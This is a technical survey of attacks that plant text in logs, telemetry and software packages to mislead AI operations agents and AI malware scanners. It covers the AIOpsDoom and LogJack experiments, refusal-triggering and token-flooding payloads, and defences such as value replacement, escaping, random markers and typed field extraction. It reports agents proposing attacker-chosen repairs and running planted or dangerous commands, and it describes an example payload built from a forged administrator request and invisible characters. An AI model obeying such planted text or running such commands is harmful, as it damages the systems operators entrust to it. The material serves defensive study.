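Pasquini and colleagues built a tool called AIOpsDoom to test this kind of attack on AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents. The targeted agents investigate alerts by reading telemetry, which here means logs, metrics (measurements over time) and traces (records of a request's path through a system). The attacker can use only the application's public pages and interfaces, and does not know which model the agent runs on or what the application records.

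AIOpsDoom first maps the pages and forms a visitor can reach, and a network scan identifies the server software. GPT-4.1 then receives the scan, the alert the attacker expects to trigger and the harmful repair the attacker wants, and writes explanations that connect the three. In one example, the alert was for failing logins and the desired repair was to open an unrelated network port. GPT-4.1 produced ten explanations, one for each service in the scan.

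The tool puts such an explanation into requests that are likely to fail, such as requests for a missing page or to follow an unregistered user. Engineers need the failing values for debugging, so the application's normal error logging copies the explanation into the telemetry. The burst of failures can also trigger the alert that starts the agent. In a demonstration on a social network application, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the planted text.

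The agent's written reasoning shows how the planted text can end an investigation. In a published example, the agent first noted that network errors, dropped packets and memory use looked normal. It planned to read logs from the web server and several other services. After reading the web server's log, which contained the false explanation, it concluded that it had a cause and a fix and should submit its answer.

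Pasquini and colleagues ran their main experiment on three demonstration applications: the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They tested two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash adds supervision of the workflow and lessons from past failures. The attacker wanted one of three repairs: adding a malicious package source, downgrading software to a vulnerable version or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times.

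None of the applications had a fault. The alert went off when more than 100 requests failed within a minute, and AIOpsDoom had caused those failures. A correct diagnosis would therefore have blamed the suspicious requests. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. Another model, o4-mini, compared the agent's proposed repair with the one the attacker intended. The researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes.

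| Condition | Runs in which the agent proposed the attacker's repair |
|---|---|
| Social network | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| Online shop | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Hotel booking | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| ReAct | 82 of 90 (91%) |
| Flash | 80 of 90 (89%) |
| GPT-4o | 86 of 90 (96%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 of 90 (84%) |
| Downgrade to a vulnerable version | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Malicious package source | 53 of 60 (88%) |
| Weaker security setting | 53 of 60 (88%) |
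| All runs | 162 of 180 (90%) |

These counts come from the 2025 version of the paper. The version for the 2026 USENIX Security conference also gives 90% but sorts 20 failed runs by cause, two more than the table implies. Koetzle and Pasquini give 89.2% in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* The differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

The hotel site was the hardest target because an outsider could write only into its traces, which recorded the requested web addresses. Address encoding garbled the explanation, and the agent sometimes ignored it. The online shop logged far less of what the attacker sent than the social network did. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the tool planted about 5.5 records per 100 requests on the shop, compared with 75 on the social network. The attack still worked in 92% of runs on the shop, so it can succeed even when few requests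 plant a record.

Even the most resistant combination, Flash on GPT-4.1, proposed the attacker's repair in 37 of 45 runs. The researchers also varied what started the agent. The attack succeeded in all ten runs when an alert for failed logins started the agent, and in 11 of 15 when the agent ran on a schedule with no alert. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so an operator cannot infer from these rates how a current model would do.

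### Why a plausible cause worked where an order failed

The same researchers repeated the attack with ten standard prompt injections in place of the false explanations. They used the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o, an easy combination for the attacker, and switched off the model's external safeguards. They tried each injection three times, and none succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of cases, ignored it in 42.9%, and ran out of turns in the rest.

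A false explanation planted in the application's text fits the agent's task, because the agent is looking for a cause and a repair and the text supplies both. An order to abandon the investigation would conflict with that task, and models have been trained to resist such orders. Pasquini and colleagues call the use of false explanations "adversarial reward-hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system finds its own shortcut to a good score, but here the attacker provides one.

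The comparison does not show that every injected instruction would fail, because the ten injections were general-purpose tricks for chatbots, including requests framed as fiction or role play, that would look odd in any server log. The successful text combined a false cause with a recommended repair, and AIOpsDoom labeled it as, for example, a proposed solution or a hint from a person. The failed injections went through the same tool, so the labels alone did not cause the success. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the false cause from that of the recommendation.

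General injection detectors missed most of the planted explanations. Pasquini and colleagues ran three of them on every line the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the attacks, and DataSentinel, a research system, flagged 15%. None of the three flagged harmless lines, but this means little for the first two, which flagged nothing at all. The researchers suggest that the detectors failed because they look for attempts to replace the agent's task, which the planted explanations do not make, and because they were trained mainly on ordinary prose, which differs from logs.

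### Replacing the text that outsiders supply

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, withholds from the agent any text an outsider can write. It does not try to decide whether the text is malicious, so it withholds an ordinary username as well as a planted explanation.

The operator sets up AIOpsShield before deploying the agent. AIOpsShield runs AIOpsDoom's mapping and request tools against the application, with a harmless marker in place of the false explanation, and then searches all the telemetry for the marker. If the marker appears in the username field of an error record, for instance, AIOpsShield treats that field as untrusted, but still treats the record's timestamp, error code and fixed wording as trusted.

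For loosely structured logs, a language model writes a pattern for each kind of record that shows where the variable parts are. A pattern might fit the marker but fail to match a longer or more unusual value, so AIOpsShield replaces the marker with five random strings and requires the pattern to match them all. For strictly structured records, ordinary code derives the pattern. Outsiders cannot influence this stage through the telemetry because it does not yet contain their text.

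Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted value with a label and a number. A username containing a false explanation becomes something like "User#12". The same value always gets the same replacement, so the agent can still detect repeated failures by one user. In the running example, the judge would still receive the record of failed logins to the photo-backup application, but without the advice about server versions. A human operator could still read the original log.

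The setup produced 84 patterns for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attacks, none succeeded. This is strong evidence that replacement works on the fields the setup finds, but weaker evidence that the setup finds every field, because the attack and the defence used the same tools to find where an outsider can write. The repeat test could not reveal a field that both had missed. The researchers answer that defenders know their own source code and can add missing entry points by hand. They also recommend checking the patterns manually, and they accept that the patterns may miss records without a regular structure.

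To measure how replacement affects normal performance, they ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on 12 ordinary tasks, three times each, with no attack. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The one-run difference could easily be chance, but the test was too narrow to show that replacement does no harm. The tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a misconfigured network port and a missing database user, and an outsider's input would seldom help to explain either. Three tasks required the agent to analyse the cause, and it failed every run of these with or without the shield. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about how replacement affects diagnosis itself.

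AIOpsShield does not help against a hostile application, because it trusts the fixed wording that the application's developer writes. Pasquini and colleagues say it does not cover attackers who compromise the software supply chain, install a malicious tool for the agent or poison another source that the agent reads. Support tickets may be one such source for an attacker who can file them. AIOpsShield's replacement of text also leaves the failed requests in the log, so an outsider can still create a misleading burst of errors but cannot attach a proposed repair to it.

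### Commands planted in cloud logs

*LogJack*, by the independent researcher Harsh Shah, tests whether an agent debugging systems on Amazon's cloud will run a command it finds in a log. The benchmark contains 42 pieces of text in five categories: 17 application logs, eight stored error reports, eight outputs from automated software builds, six logs from small cloud functions and three records of account activity. Twenty-six contain commands for aims such as gaining permissions, copying data or changing settings, and another six contain commands that would let the attacker run their own code. The other ten are harmless controls, including reports of resolved incidents that list repairs someone has already made.

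Shah wrote the attacks in three styles. Some openly claimed to override the agent's instructions, some imitated references to company repair manuals, and some split a command across lines or hid it inside structured data. He ran eight models under three prompts. The "active" prompt told the model it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added an instruction to report findings without making repairs. The "encouraged" prompt told the model to carry out any fix it identified.

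Each model received each text five times under each prompt, for 160 attack trials per model and prompt. The test system intercepted every command, so nothing ran, and it stopped the conversation at the first command it classed as dangerous. "Verbatim" in the table means that this first dangerous command matched the planted command exactly.

| Model | Verbatim, active prompt | Any dangerous command, active prompt | Any dangerous command, harmless controls, active prompt | Model noticed an injection, active prompt | Verbatim, passive prompt |
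|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% | 0% |

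*LogJack* does not isolate the reason for this spread, but its results point to at least two differences between models. One is how readily a model acts on text in a log. Devstral, for example, justified running a planted command by pointing out that the logs documented the fix. Another is how readily a model runs dangerous commands in general. Llama ran them in 44% of trials on the harmless controls, so an operator would have had trouble with it even without an attacker.

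The two Claude models recognised attacks far more often than the other models and had the lowest verbatim rates. But recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet never ran the planted command first, but it ran a dangerous command of its own in 31 of 160 attack trials and in none of its 50 control trials. The test stopped there, so nobody knows whether Sonnet would have run the planted command next. Opus ran dangerous commands slightly more often on the controls than on the attacks, so the planted text may not explain all of its 15.6% rate. In another case, Gemini removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system.

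The style of the planted text mattered too. GPT-4o resisted one openly worded override in all five trials but ran a command attributed to a company procedure in all five. Blunt orders also failed in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment. This consistency is a reason to treat the percentages cautiously, because if five trials of the same text tend to give the same result, an operator learns less about new attacks from 160 trials of 32 texts than from trials of 160 different texts.

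For the six attacks that would let an outsider run their own code, Llama and Gemini each complied in 29 of 30 trials under the active prompt, and GPT-4o complied in 22. Neither Claude model complied under any prompt. Encouraging a model to act did not always make it more vulnerable, since it raised GPT-4o's count to 28 but lowered Llama's to 19.

The passive prompt was far more effective, but *LogJack* counted only attempts to run commands, so a model that ended its report by recommending the planted command would have counted as safe. This matters for the supervisor in the running example because its judge has no tools and can do harm only through what it writes.

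### What the commercial filters caught

Shah passed each piece of text through commercial and open-source filters, which recorded their findings without blocking anything. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attacks, an openly worded override, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless control. Amazon's Bedrock filter does not inspect the results of tool calls, so it never examined the logs.

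The filters recognised the same attacks once Shah removed the surrounding log format, so the timestamps, service names and error messages had been enough to hide them. This supports Pasquini and colleagues' explanation for why detectors fail on logs. Shah reported the problem to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its safety filters.

Filters can also check the agent's output. *LogJack* reports that this "partially succeeds" because dangerous commands often contain recognisable patterns, but it gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how many of the planted commands such a filter would have stopped.

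### Matching the defence to the attack

AIOpsDoom plants a false explanation, and *LogJack* plants a command. The two experiments also measure different stages of an attack. The chance that planted text causes a harmful repair is

P(harm) = P(read) × P(adopted | read) × P(carried out | adopted)

where "adopted" means that the model proposes the attacker's repair or tries to run it. AIOpsDoom had to get its text into the telemetry before an agent could read it, so its 90% covers the first two factors together. *LogJack* put the text directly into the material that the agent was there to investigate, so its rates mainly reflect the second factor. Neither experiment measured how often a real organisation would let the repair go ahead. The 90% and the 86.2% therefore do not show which attack is more dangerous.

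| Defence | False explanation, as in AIOpsDoom | Planted command, as in *LogJack* |
|---|---|---|
| General injection filters on the input | Missed 85% to 100% | Caught at most 1 of 32 |
| Replacing outsiders' values | No attack succeeded when repeated | Untested |
| Telling the agent not to make repairs | Untested; the diagnosis could still recommend the repair | Verbatim rate below 2% for seven of eight models, 30% for Llama |
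| Checking commands before they run | Untested | Partial success, with no rate given |

Replacement should also stop a planted command that arrives as a username or another separate value. It is poorly suited to some of *LogJack*'s material, such as free-prose incident reports, where the command is part of the text the agent needs to read. A failed login would not normally create an incident report, so an attacker would need another way to write one.

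Checking commands can stop an agent from downloading and running an unknown program, because that command looks dangerous whatever the reason for it, but it can miss a harmful repair that looks routine. A downgrade to an older server version may look like ordinary maintenance, and AIOpsDoom was most successful with that repair. To reject it, the checker would need information showing that the version is vulnerable or that the diagnosis is false. If the false diagnosis comes from a hostile application's own wording, replacing values supplied by outsiders does not help. The operator then has to restrict the diagnosis to a fixed set of codes or control which repairs can go ahead without approval.

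## How application text stops the check from answering

An attacker may not need a READY verdict if the operator's code lets an application through when the judge returns no verdict. For example, a package scanner might raise an alert only when the model reports malware. Such a scanner treats a file the model refused to analyse the same as one it found harmless.

Application text can prevent a verdict in three ways. It can trigger the model's safety refusal. It can be so long that the evidence no longer fits in the prompt, or that the check exceeds its time limit or budget. It can lead the model to answer in a format the operator's code cannot parse. An outsider can use the same methods to harm an honest application if the operator counts a missing verdict as a failure.

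### Text written to trigger a refusal

Shai-Hulud is a worm that steals developers' credentials, which its operators can use to publish more infected packages on public registries. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes an npm sample of the worm that the software security company JFrog examined. The package kept a real library's code as cover and added a file that ran during installation. That file decoded and ran a large block of scrambled code and suppressed errors so that the installation still appeared to succeed.

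The attackers had put a long plain-English passage above the scrambled code. It resembled material about classified weapon systems and only had to make the model decline to answer. Unlike Skynet's planted text, which included a request for a clean verdict, it contained no request for a verdict.

Cohen attributes the refusals to a guardrail, a separate safety layer that inspects the model's input and output. When the guardrail detects a forbidden subject, it replaces the model's reply with a refusal. It checks the whole input at once, so the passage would also work at the end of a file. Putting the passage first helps against agents that read a file in order, because they may stop before they reach any code.

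JFrog gave the same file to several models through chat windows, APIs, a coding agent and a local installation. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every mode. Gemini's chatbot caught the malware, but a guardrail blocked Gemini's reply through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted passage and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, the model had noted the suspicious code in a partial reply before the guardrail removed the reply. A more capable model would not have prevented the blocking, because the model was already detecting the malware. Cohen expects the results to change as vendors adjust their guardrails.

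Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports a similar passage in packages on PyPI, the Python registry. The attackers put it in a comment at the top of a JavaScript file, along with fake system instructions. The software that runs JavaScript skips comments, so the passage does not affect the malware, but a language model given the file reads it. Security Boulevard (2026) dates this addition to 8 June 2026. SecurityWeek counted at least 29 packages in that day's wave. Socket's count of 471 affected releases across npm and PyPI covers the whole campaign, not just the files with refusal text.

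Dataminr, a threat-monitoring company, had already reported that a criminal group called TeamPCP used strings that make Anthropic's models refuse, to block automated code analysis.

These reports show that the attackers shipped the text, but they contain much less evidence about whether it worked. Socket explains how it could cause refusals or confusion in weak scanners but reports no test. JFrog tested general-purpose models, not scanners in production. Tom's Hardware, in *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, describes one user's test in which a Claude chat paused on the file, but calls the test unscientific and expects dedicated scanners to be better configured. Socket's AI scanner flagged a malicious package from the same campaign, but that package contained only a loader, not the file with the refusal text. The text can therefore stop some models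 in ordinary set-ups, but it is unclear whether it ever got a package past a working scanner.

### Text that fills the prompt or exhausts the budget

On 16 June 2026, Socket described an npm package that combined prompt injection with token flooding, which means adding large amounts of text to overload a model. Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of Socket's posts, says the package's very large main file was filled with text likely to trigger refusals, fake instructions to override the scanner's own, and repetitive comments. The file also hid executable code under several layers of obfuscation. Socket presented the package as a test of AI malware scanners. According to Plushcap, it may have been closer to protest or trolling than to a serious attack. The digest gives no measurement of the package's effect on any scanner.

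Flooding exploits the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. If the window holds C tokens, the operator's template takes m, the application text takes n and the answer needs r, then the whole check fits only if

m + n + r ≤ C

An attacker controls the length of the application text. If the text is too long for one call, the operator has to reject it, cut it or split it across several calls. Suppose a scanner splits files into pieces of 10,000 tokens and pays for at most 20 calls per package. It reads only the first 200,000 tokens, so an attacker can hide malicious code from it by adding enough padding to push the code to token 250,000. A short loop can generate that padding, while the operator pays for every token the model reads.

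With a larger context window, an attacker needs more padding, but a single package can also cost more to check. An operator can limit the cost by counting tokens before making any call. A package over the limit then gets no verdict, even if the model found nothing wrong with the part it read.

### Four ways the supervisor can lose its verdict

In the running example, the supervisor's code has to recognise when it has received none of its three labels, which is harder than it sounds.

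If the photo-backup application prints a passage about weapons, the judge may refuse to answer. A refusal can still contain a label. If the reply is "I cannot determine whether the application is READY", a parser that searches the whole reply finds READY and the supervisor opens the application. A parser that accepts only a bare label avoids this. Retrying with the same text and model will probably produce another refusal, and the diagnosis prompt may fail too because it contains the same application text.

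Very long application text can make the check time out, for example if the supervisor stops waiting after 20 seconds. If the supervisor then keeps the application's previous verdict, a hostile update stays marked READY because an earlier, harmless version passed. The supervisor therefore has to clear the old verdict before each check. One retry is reasonable, since a slow network or a busy provider can also cause a timeout, but unlimited retries would let one application with very long text delay the checks on all the others.

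The supervisor collects 40 log lines, but that does not limit their length. A hostile application can print one enormous line, and the supervisor's code may then truncate the prompt to fit. Cutting older log lines may remove an error message, and cutting the end of the prompt may remove the template's request for a label. Truncation is the easiest of the four to miss because the judge may still return a valid READY based on only part of the evidence.

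The supervisor can reduce this risk by capping the length of each line, so that one long login name cannot push out a nearby disk error. It should also record every cut. Whether a cut should invalidate the verdict depends on what it removed, since losing the end of an oversized username matters less than losing ten lines of errors.

A judge model that reasons before answering may also reach its output limit before it gives a label. Model providers usually return a code indicating why the output stopped, and the supervisor can check that code before it looks for a label.

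Text in the log may cause a parse error by leading the judge to answer in another language, wrap its label in an explanation or name all three labels. This is a use of what Damianakis and Psounis call output coercion, except that here the attacker gains from a useless answer. If the reply contains both READY and FAILED, the supervisor has no sound basis for choosing either, but a parser that takes the first label it finds will still return a verdict.

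The supervisor can record all four cases with one additional internal value, NO_VERDICT, and store the cause beside it. Only the supervisor's code should set this value. The operator can then choose one policy for missing verdicts, so that the outcome does not depend on how the program happens to handle each error.

### Pass, failure or another method

The operator can count NO_VERDICT as a pass, count it as a failure or send the application to another method. Let q be the chance that the judge gives no usable answer, a the chance of READY when it does answer, and b the chance that the other method accepts the application. The application's overall chance of acceptance is then

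- q + (1 − q)a if a missing verdict counts as a pass
- (1 − q)a if it counts as a failure
- qb + (1 − q)a if it goes to the other method

The table uses invented rates to show the consequences. When the judge answers, it accepts 10% of hostile applications and 97% of honest ones. The other method accepts 30% of hostile applications and 95% of honest ones.

| Situation | Accepted if no verdict is a pass | Accepted if no verdict is a failure | Accepted if another method decides |
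|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile application prevents 90% of answers | 91.0% | 1.0% | 28.0% |
| Honest application, 2% of answers missing by accident | 97.1% | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Honest application, outsider prevents 90% of answers | 99.7% | 9.7% | 95.2% |

Passing applications by default when the judge doesn't answer keeps legitimate ones available, but the judge then gives almost no protection against an attacker who can make it refuse. Failing them by default removes the attacker's reason to cause refusals, but makes the operator's applications depend on the model provider. During a provider outage, the supervisor rejects every application it tries to start. A provider can also withdraw a model at short notice. According to Plushcap, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for all customers in June 2026, three days after launch, to comply with a US government directive.

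Sending missing verdicts to another method is usually the best of the three policies, but it gives the attacker some choice over which method examines the application. In the example, stopping the judge from answering raises the hostile application's chance of acceptance from 10% to 28%, because the other method is more lenient. The policy removes this advantage only if the other method is at least as hard as the judge for a hostile application to satisfy.

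Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a null result and sending the file to static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it), a sandbox or a person. He also advises operators to keep conventional checks running whatever the model's result. The JFrog sample contained several warning signs that such checks could detect. It was presented as containing only type definitions, which have no reason to run anything, but it ran code during installation. It also decoded and executed a scrambled string, and it depended on Bun, a program for running JavaScript that such a package doesn't need.

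Some scanners already search for the planted text. The scanner in *Hunting Malicious NPM Packages with AI* downloads each changed package and first applies pattern rules, including rules for prompt injection. A refusal passage that matches one of these rules can get the package flagged before any model reads it. The rules skip some files, such as the README, so if a scanner later gives those files to a model, the model could still read planted text that the rules never checked.

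Conventional checks also miss malicious code. Socket found packages in the June campaign that hid the malware's launch code inside a compiled component, where a review of the Python source would not find it. Another package contained a loader that searched the computer for malicious code instead of carrying it, so a rule that expects both in one package could miss it. npm now holds each new release for five to 15 minutes while an automated system scans it, but ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reported in September 2026 that four packages with an already documented Shai-Hulud payload had passed this scan.

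For the photo-backup application, the other method could be a probe that runs on another machine, uploads a test photograph and tries to retrieve it. The application cannot make the probe refuse by printing a passage about weapons. But the operator has to write such a probe for each kind of application, and a semantic check was attractive partly because it avoided that work.

### Making an honest application fail

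An outsider can exploit a fail-by-default policy with a single login attempt. Suppose the photo-backup application is healthy and the outsider enters, as a username, a passage that triggers a refusal. The application logs the username, the judge refuses to answer, and the supervisor counts the missing verdict as FAILED. If the supervisor then stops the application, the outsider has caused an outage even though the judge never reported a fault.

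The outage may last because a stopped application writes no new log lines, so the passage stays among the last 40. If the supervisor restarts the application and collects old lines along with new ones, the next check may fail for the same reason. Collecting only lines written since the restart removes the old passage, but the outsider can put it back in the log by trying to log in again.

JFrog's test does not show how easily text entered in a login field would trigger a guardrail. The passage in its sample came at the start of a file. Many login fields accept only short values, and a short passage among ordinary log lines may not have the same effect. Flooding is also harder if the application limits the length of what it logs, although an outsider can still send many requests.

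If the operator has people review cases where the check gives no verdict, the outsider can instead overload the reviewers. Planting one username in each of 300 applications would create 25 hours of work at five minutes per review. A hostile application could be in the same queue, and tired reviewers might approve it along with the false alarms. An automated probe should therefore handle most of these cases before they reach a person.

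The supervisor can also use one extra call to repeat the check without the values that outsiders supply. If the judge refuses the full log but answers once the usernames are gone, a username probably caused the refusal. The second verdict is usable if the supervisor removed every outsider-supplied value.

It also helps to know who wrote the manipulative text. Cohen advises operators to treat an attempt to manipulate the scanner as evidence against the file. This is sound for a package, because whoever published the release also supplied the text. Text in a log may have come from any outsider who could reach the login page, and an operator who treats it as evidence against the application causes the outage that the outsider wanted.

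A refusal by itself is weaker evidence than a recognised attempt at manipulation, even for a package. Legitimate software for biology or weapons control may contain text on subjects that a guardrail blocks, and a tool for testing AI scanners may include refusal text as sample data. An operator who rejected every package that triggered a refusal would exclude some of this legitimate software.

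## Cleaning and marking the text before the model reads it

Sanitisation means removing, escaping, marking or replacing parts of application text before the judge reads it. Ordinary code does most of this, so an operator can be certain of some results, for example that no username in the prompt is longer than 64 characters. Being certain of the verdict is much harder, because the judge responds to the text's meaning, which cleaning often leaves intact.

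As in the earlier case, the photo-backup application has run out of disk space and an outsider wants a READY verdict. This time the outsider tries to log in under a long username. The username begins with a line break and a copy of the tag that marks the end of the log in the supervisor's template. It continues with a message, supposedly from the operator's administrator, that asks for the label READY and has invisible characters inside the words a filter might look for. The username ends with a false report that someone has just added disk space. The application logs the time, a fixed phrase about a failed login, the username and the sender's address. Two lines later it logs a genuine failed write, so the correct verdict is FAILED.

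### Control characters and invisible characters

Zero-width characters take up no space on a screen, but software counts them as characters. A filter that searches for "administrator" misses the word if a zero-width character sits between two of its letters, although a language model may still read it correctly. Control characters are instructions to a display, and some make a terminal erase text, so the operator and the judge can read different versions of the same log.

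The supervisor can delete every character on a list, which guarantees that none of them reaches the judge. In the example, this only makes the administrator's message easier to read, but it is still worth doing first because the keyword filter can then match whole words. It does not remove look-alike letters such as the Cyrillic "а", which looks the same as the Latin "a" but is needed in Russian usernames.

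Deleting invisible characters can also destroy evidence. Persian and several Indian languages use zero-width characters in normal spelling, and a backup may fail because two filenames differ only by an invisible character. If the supervisor instead replaces each invisible character with a visible code, it keeps that information and also shows when a username contained an unexpected character.

The application's logging code should replace the line break in the username with a visible escape code before it reaches the log, where it would create a false line. The replacement belongs there because the logging code can still identify where the username ends. Deleting line breaks from the finished log would run the lines of genuine multi-line error reports together and still not show who wrote which part.

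### Escaping, and why it works for databases

Escaping a character means replacing it with a code that stands for it. If the supervisor escapes the angle brackets in the application text, the exact closing tag appears only once in the prompt, where the operator put it, so any ordinary program that splits the prompt at that tag will split it correctly. The operator can be equally sure of a chat format's reserved markers, as long as the software always converts application text into ordinary tokens.

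Programmers have long used escaping to protect databases. A program that looks up a customer puts the customer's name between quotation marks in a command written in SQL, the standard database language. A quotation mark inside the name could end the quoted part early, and the database would run the rest of the name as a command. Escaping marks such characters so that the database reads them as part of the name. This works because the database reads commands by a fixed grammar, in which only a few known characters can end a quoted string. The command therefore keeps the same structure whatever the name is, and a programmer can prove this without knowing what any name means.

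Language models have no such grammar, so no rule about characters can separate evidence of a fault from instructions to the judge. The judge can still recognise a fake closing tag as the end of a log after its brackets are escaped, and a row of dashes followed by a plain statement that the log has ended contains nothing to escape. An instruction works through its meaning, which an attacker can express in any number of wordings, languages and layouts. If the operator encoded the text heavily enough to make an instruction unreadable to the judge, the disk error would be unreadable too.

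In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ, a defence that puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains a model to follow only the first. They put a plain-language imitation of system instructions in the data channel, and the attack succeeded in every case they tried. Escaping still takes little effort and loses little evidence, though a judge may find a log full of web-page code harder to read once every bracket has been replaced with an escape code.

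### Random boundary markers

The outsider could copy the supervisor's closing tag because many templates use the same tags. If the supervisor generates a new marker for each check from 128 random bits, the chance of guessing it is one in 2¹²⁸. The supervisor must not reuse a marker or let it leak, for example through a diagnosis that quotes the prompt. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a defence called Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which varies both the markers and the layout of the prompt.

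With this in place, the outsider's closing tag matches nothing. The administrator's message and the false report remain, now clearly inside the marked region, and the judge must still treat that region as data. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that also rely on the model not to follow instructions in untrusted text. Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On a benchmark of agent tasks, fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%. When the researchers searched for wording that worked against each defence, the success rate rose above 95% for both. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so emphasising the user's request did not help.

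Markers remove no evidence and add only a few tokens, so an operator has little reason to leave them out.

### Length limits

A limit of 64 characters would cut off the false report about disk space and perhaps part of the administrator's message, but the outsider can write a shorter message. The planted texts in *Poisoning the Watchtower* all fit within normal log fields, and a printed example of forged authority is about 50 characters long. A limit of 20 would leave little room for persuasion, but it would cut many genuine email addresses short, and the outsider could spread a message over several logins.

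Capping the length of each line guarantees that one line cannot crowd out the others. The information lost depends on where the supervisor cuts. The cause of a crash often appears near the end of a long error report, so it is safer to remove the middle and state how many characters are missing.

Shorter text may also help other defences. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that drops passages with little relevance to the user's question. An attacker who knew how the filter worked planted two on-topic passages at opposite ends of each document. The attack succeeded in 4.76% of cases on a set of short texts and 23.20% on a set of long ones. The model still answered correctly in 85.45% of cases on the short texts and 65.13% on the long ones. The filter's own creators ran these tests, using one model and questions about documents. Relevance would be a poor test in the running example, because a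 health check should consider a report about disk space.

### Keyword filters and injection detectors

A keyword filter removes listed phrases. The operator can be certain that those phrases are gone, but the outsider can reword them, for example by replacing "administrator" with "the people who run this server". Genuine logs also contain many of the words that such a list would include, for example when an application is ignoring an earlier setting, a user override is active or the system has sent a message. Removing these words may hide the reason for a fault from the judge.

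An injection detector is a model trained on examples to recognise planted instructions. It can catch wording that nobody put on a list, but detection isn't guaranteed, and general detectors missed most of the text planted in logs in the AIOpsDoom and *LogJack* experiments. A detector might flag the administrator's request for READY, but it is much less likely to flag the claim about disk space.

Detectors also raise false alarms. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* mentions NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. An operator could build a similar set from logs, including firewall entries that contain the text of a blocked attack. When a detector does raise an alarm, deleting the flagged line can remove the evidence that someone tried to log in, and cancelling the whole check lets outsiders prevent a verdict by triggering an alarm.

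*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that removing unverifiable claims from source code before the model judges it protected checks far better than telling the model to distrust those claims.

### Extracting typed fields

The supervisor can avoid judging the outsider's sentences if ordinary code parses the log first and passes on only values of fixed types, such as a time, a whole number, a network address or an event name from a list. The hostile line then becomes a time, the event LOGIN_FAILED, an arbitrary user number and an address, so no part of the username reaches the judge. Two lines later the judge reads WRITE_FAILED with the reason DISK_FULL. AIOpsShield, described earlier, works in a similar way but keeps the application's fixed wording.

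This guarantee depends on the code finding where each field begins and ends. Escaping helps again here because an ordinary program is reading the text. If the application writes its log in a structured format such as JSON and escapes quotation marks and line breaks, no part of a username can be read as the next field.

As with AIOpsShield, an outsider can still create a misleading burst of failed logins, and a hostile application can still print WRITE_OK at any time.

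Typed extraction also destroys more evidence than the other methods. It has no event name for an error that nobody anticipated, and handling such errors was a main reason for using a language model. The supervisor can keep some of this evidence by describing a value without repeating it. If the application crashes on filenames with accented letters, for example, a field can record that the name contained such letters without passing on any text an attacker wrote.

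### A direct comparison on security logs

*Poisoning the Watchtower*, published in May 2026, compares several of these defences on the same tasks. It gave the OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini synthetic security logs and asked it to classify each event, summarise it or recommend a response. Combining these three tasks with four attacks and four levels of defence produced 48 conditions, each with 200 logs. Of those 200, 120 recorded malicious activity, such as attempts to break into a database or guess passwords. The study planted text in one randomly chosen field of every malicious log, always a field that an outsider could fill.

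The planted text took one of four forms: a direct order, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the log's structure, or an order with a prefix that made it look encoded. The simplest prompt had no defence and listed the fields as plain text. The "marked fields" defence put each field between tags, with an instruction to treat the contents as untrusted data. The other two defences also used marked fields. One added a scrubber that replaced suspicious phrases with a placeholder, and the other restricted the output to fixed labels or prepared sentences.

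In the classification task, the planted text succeeded if the model labelled the malicious event benign. In the recommendation task, it succeeded if the model advised no action or discouraged escalation. In the summary task, it succeeded if the model obeyed it, left out the attack or wrongly concluded that the event was benign.

| Task and attack | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and scrubber | Marked fields and restricted output |
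|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average over all four attacks and three tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

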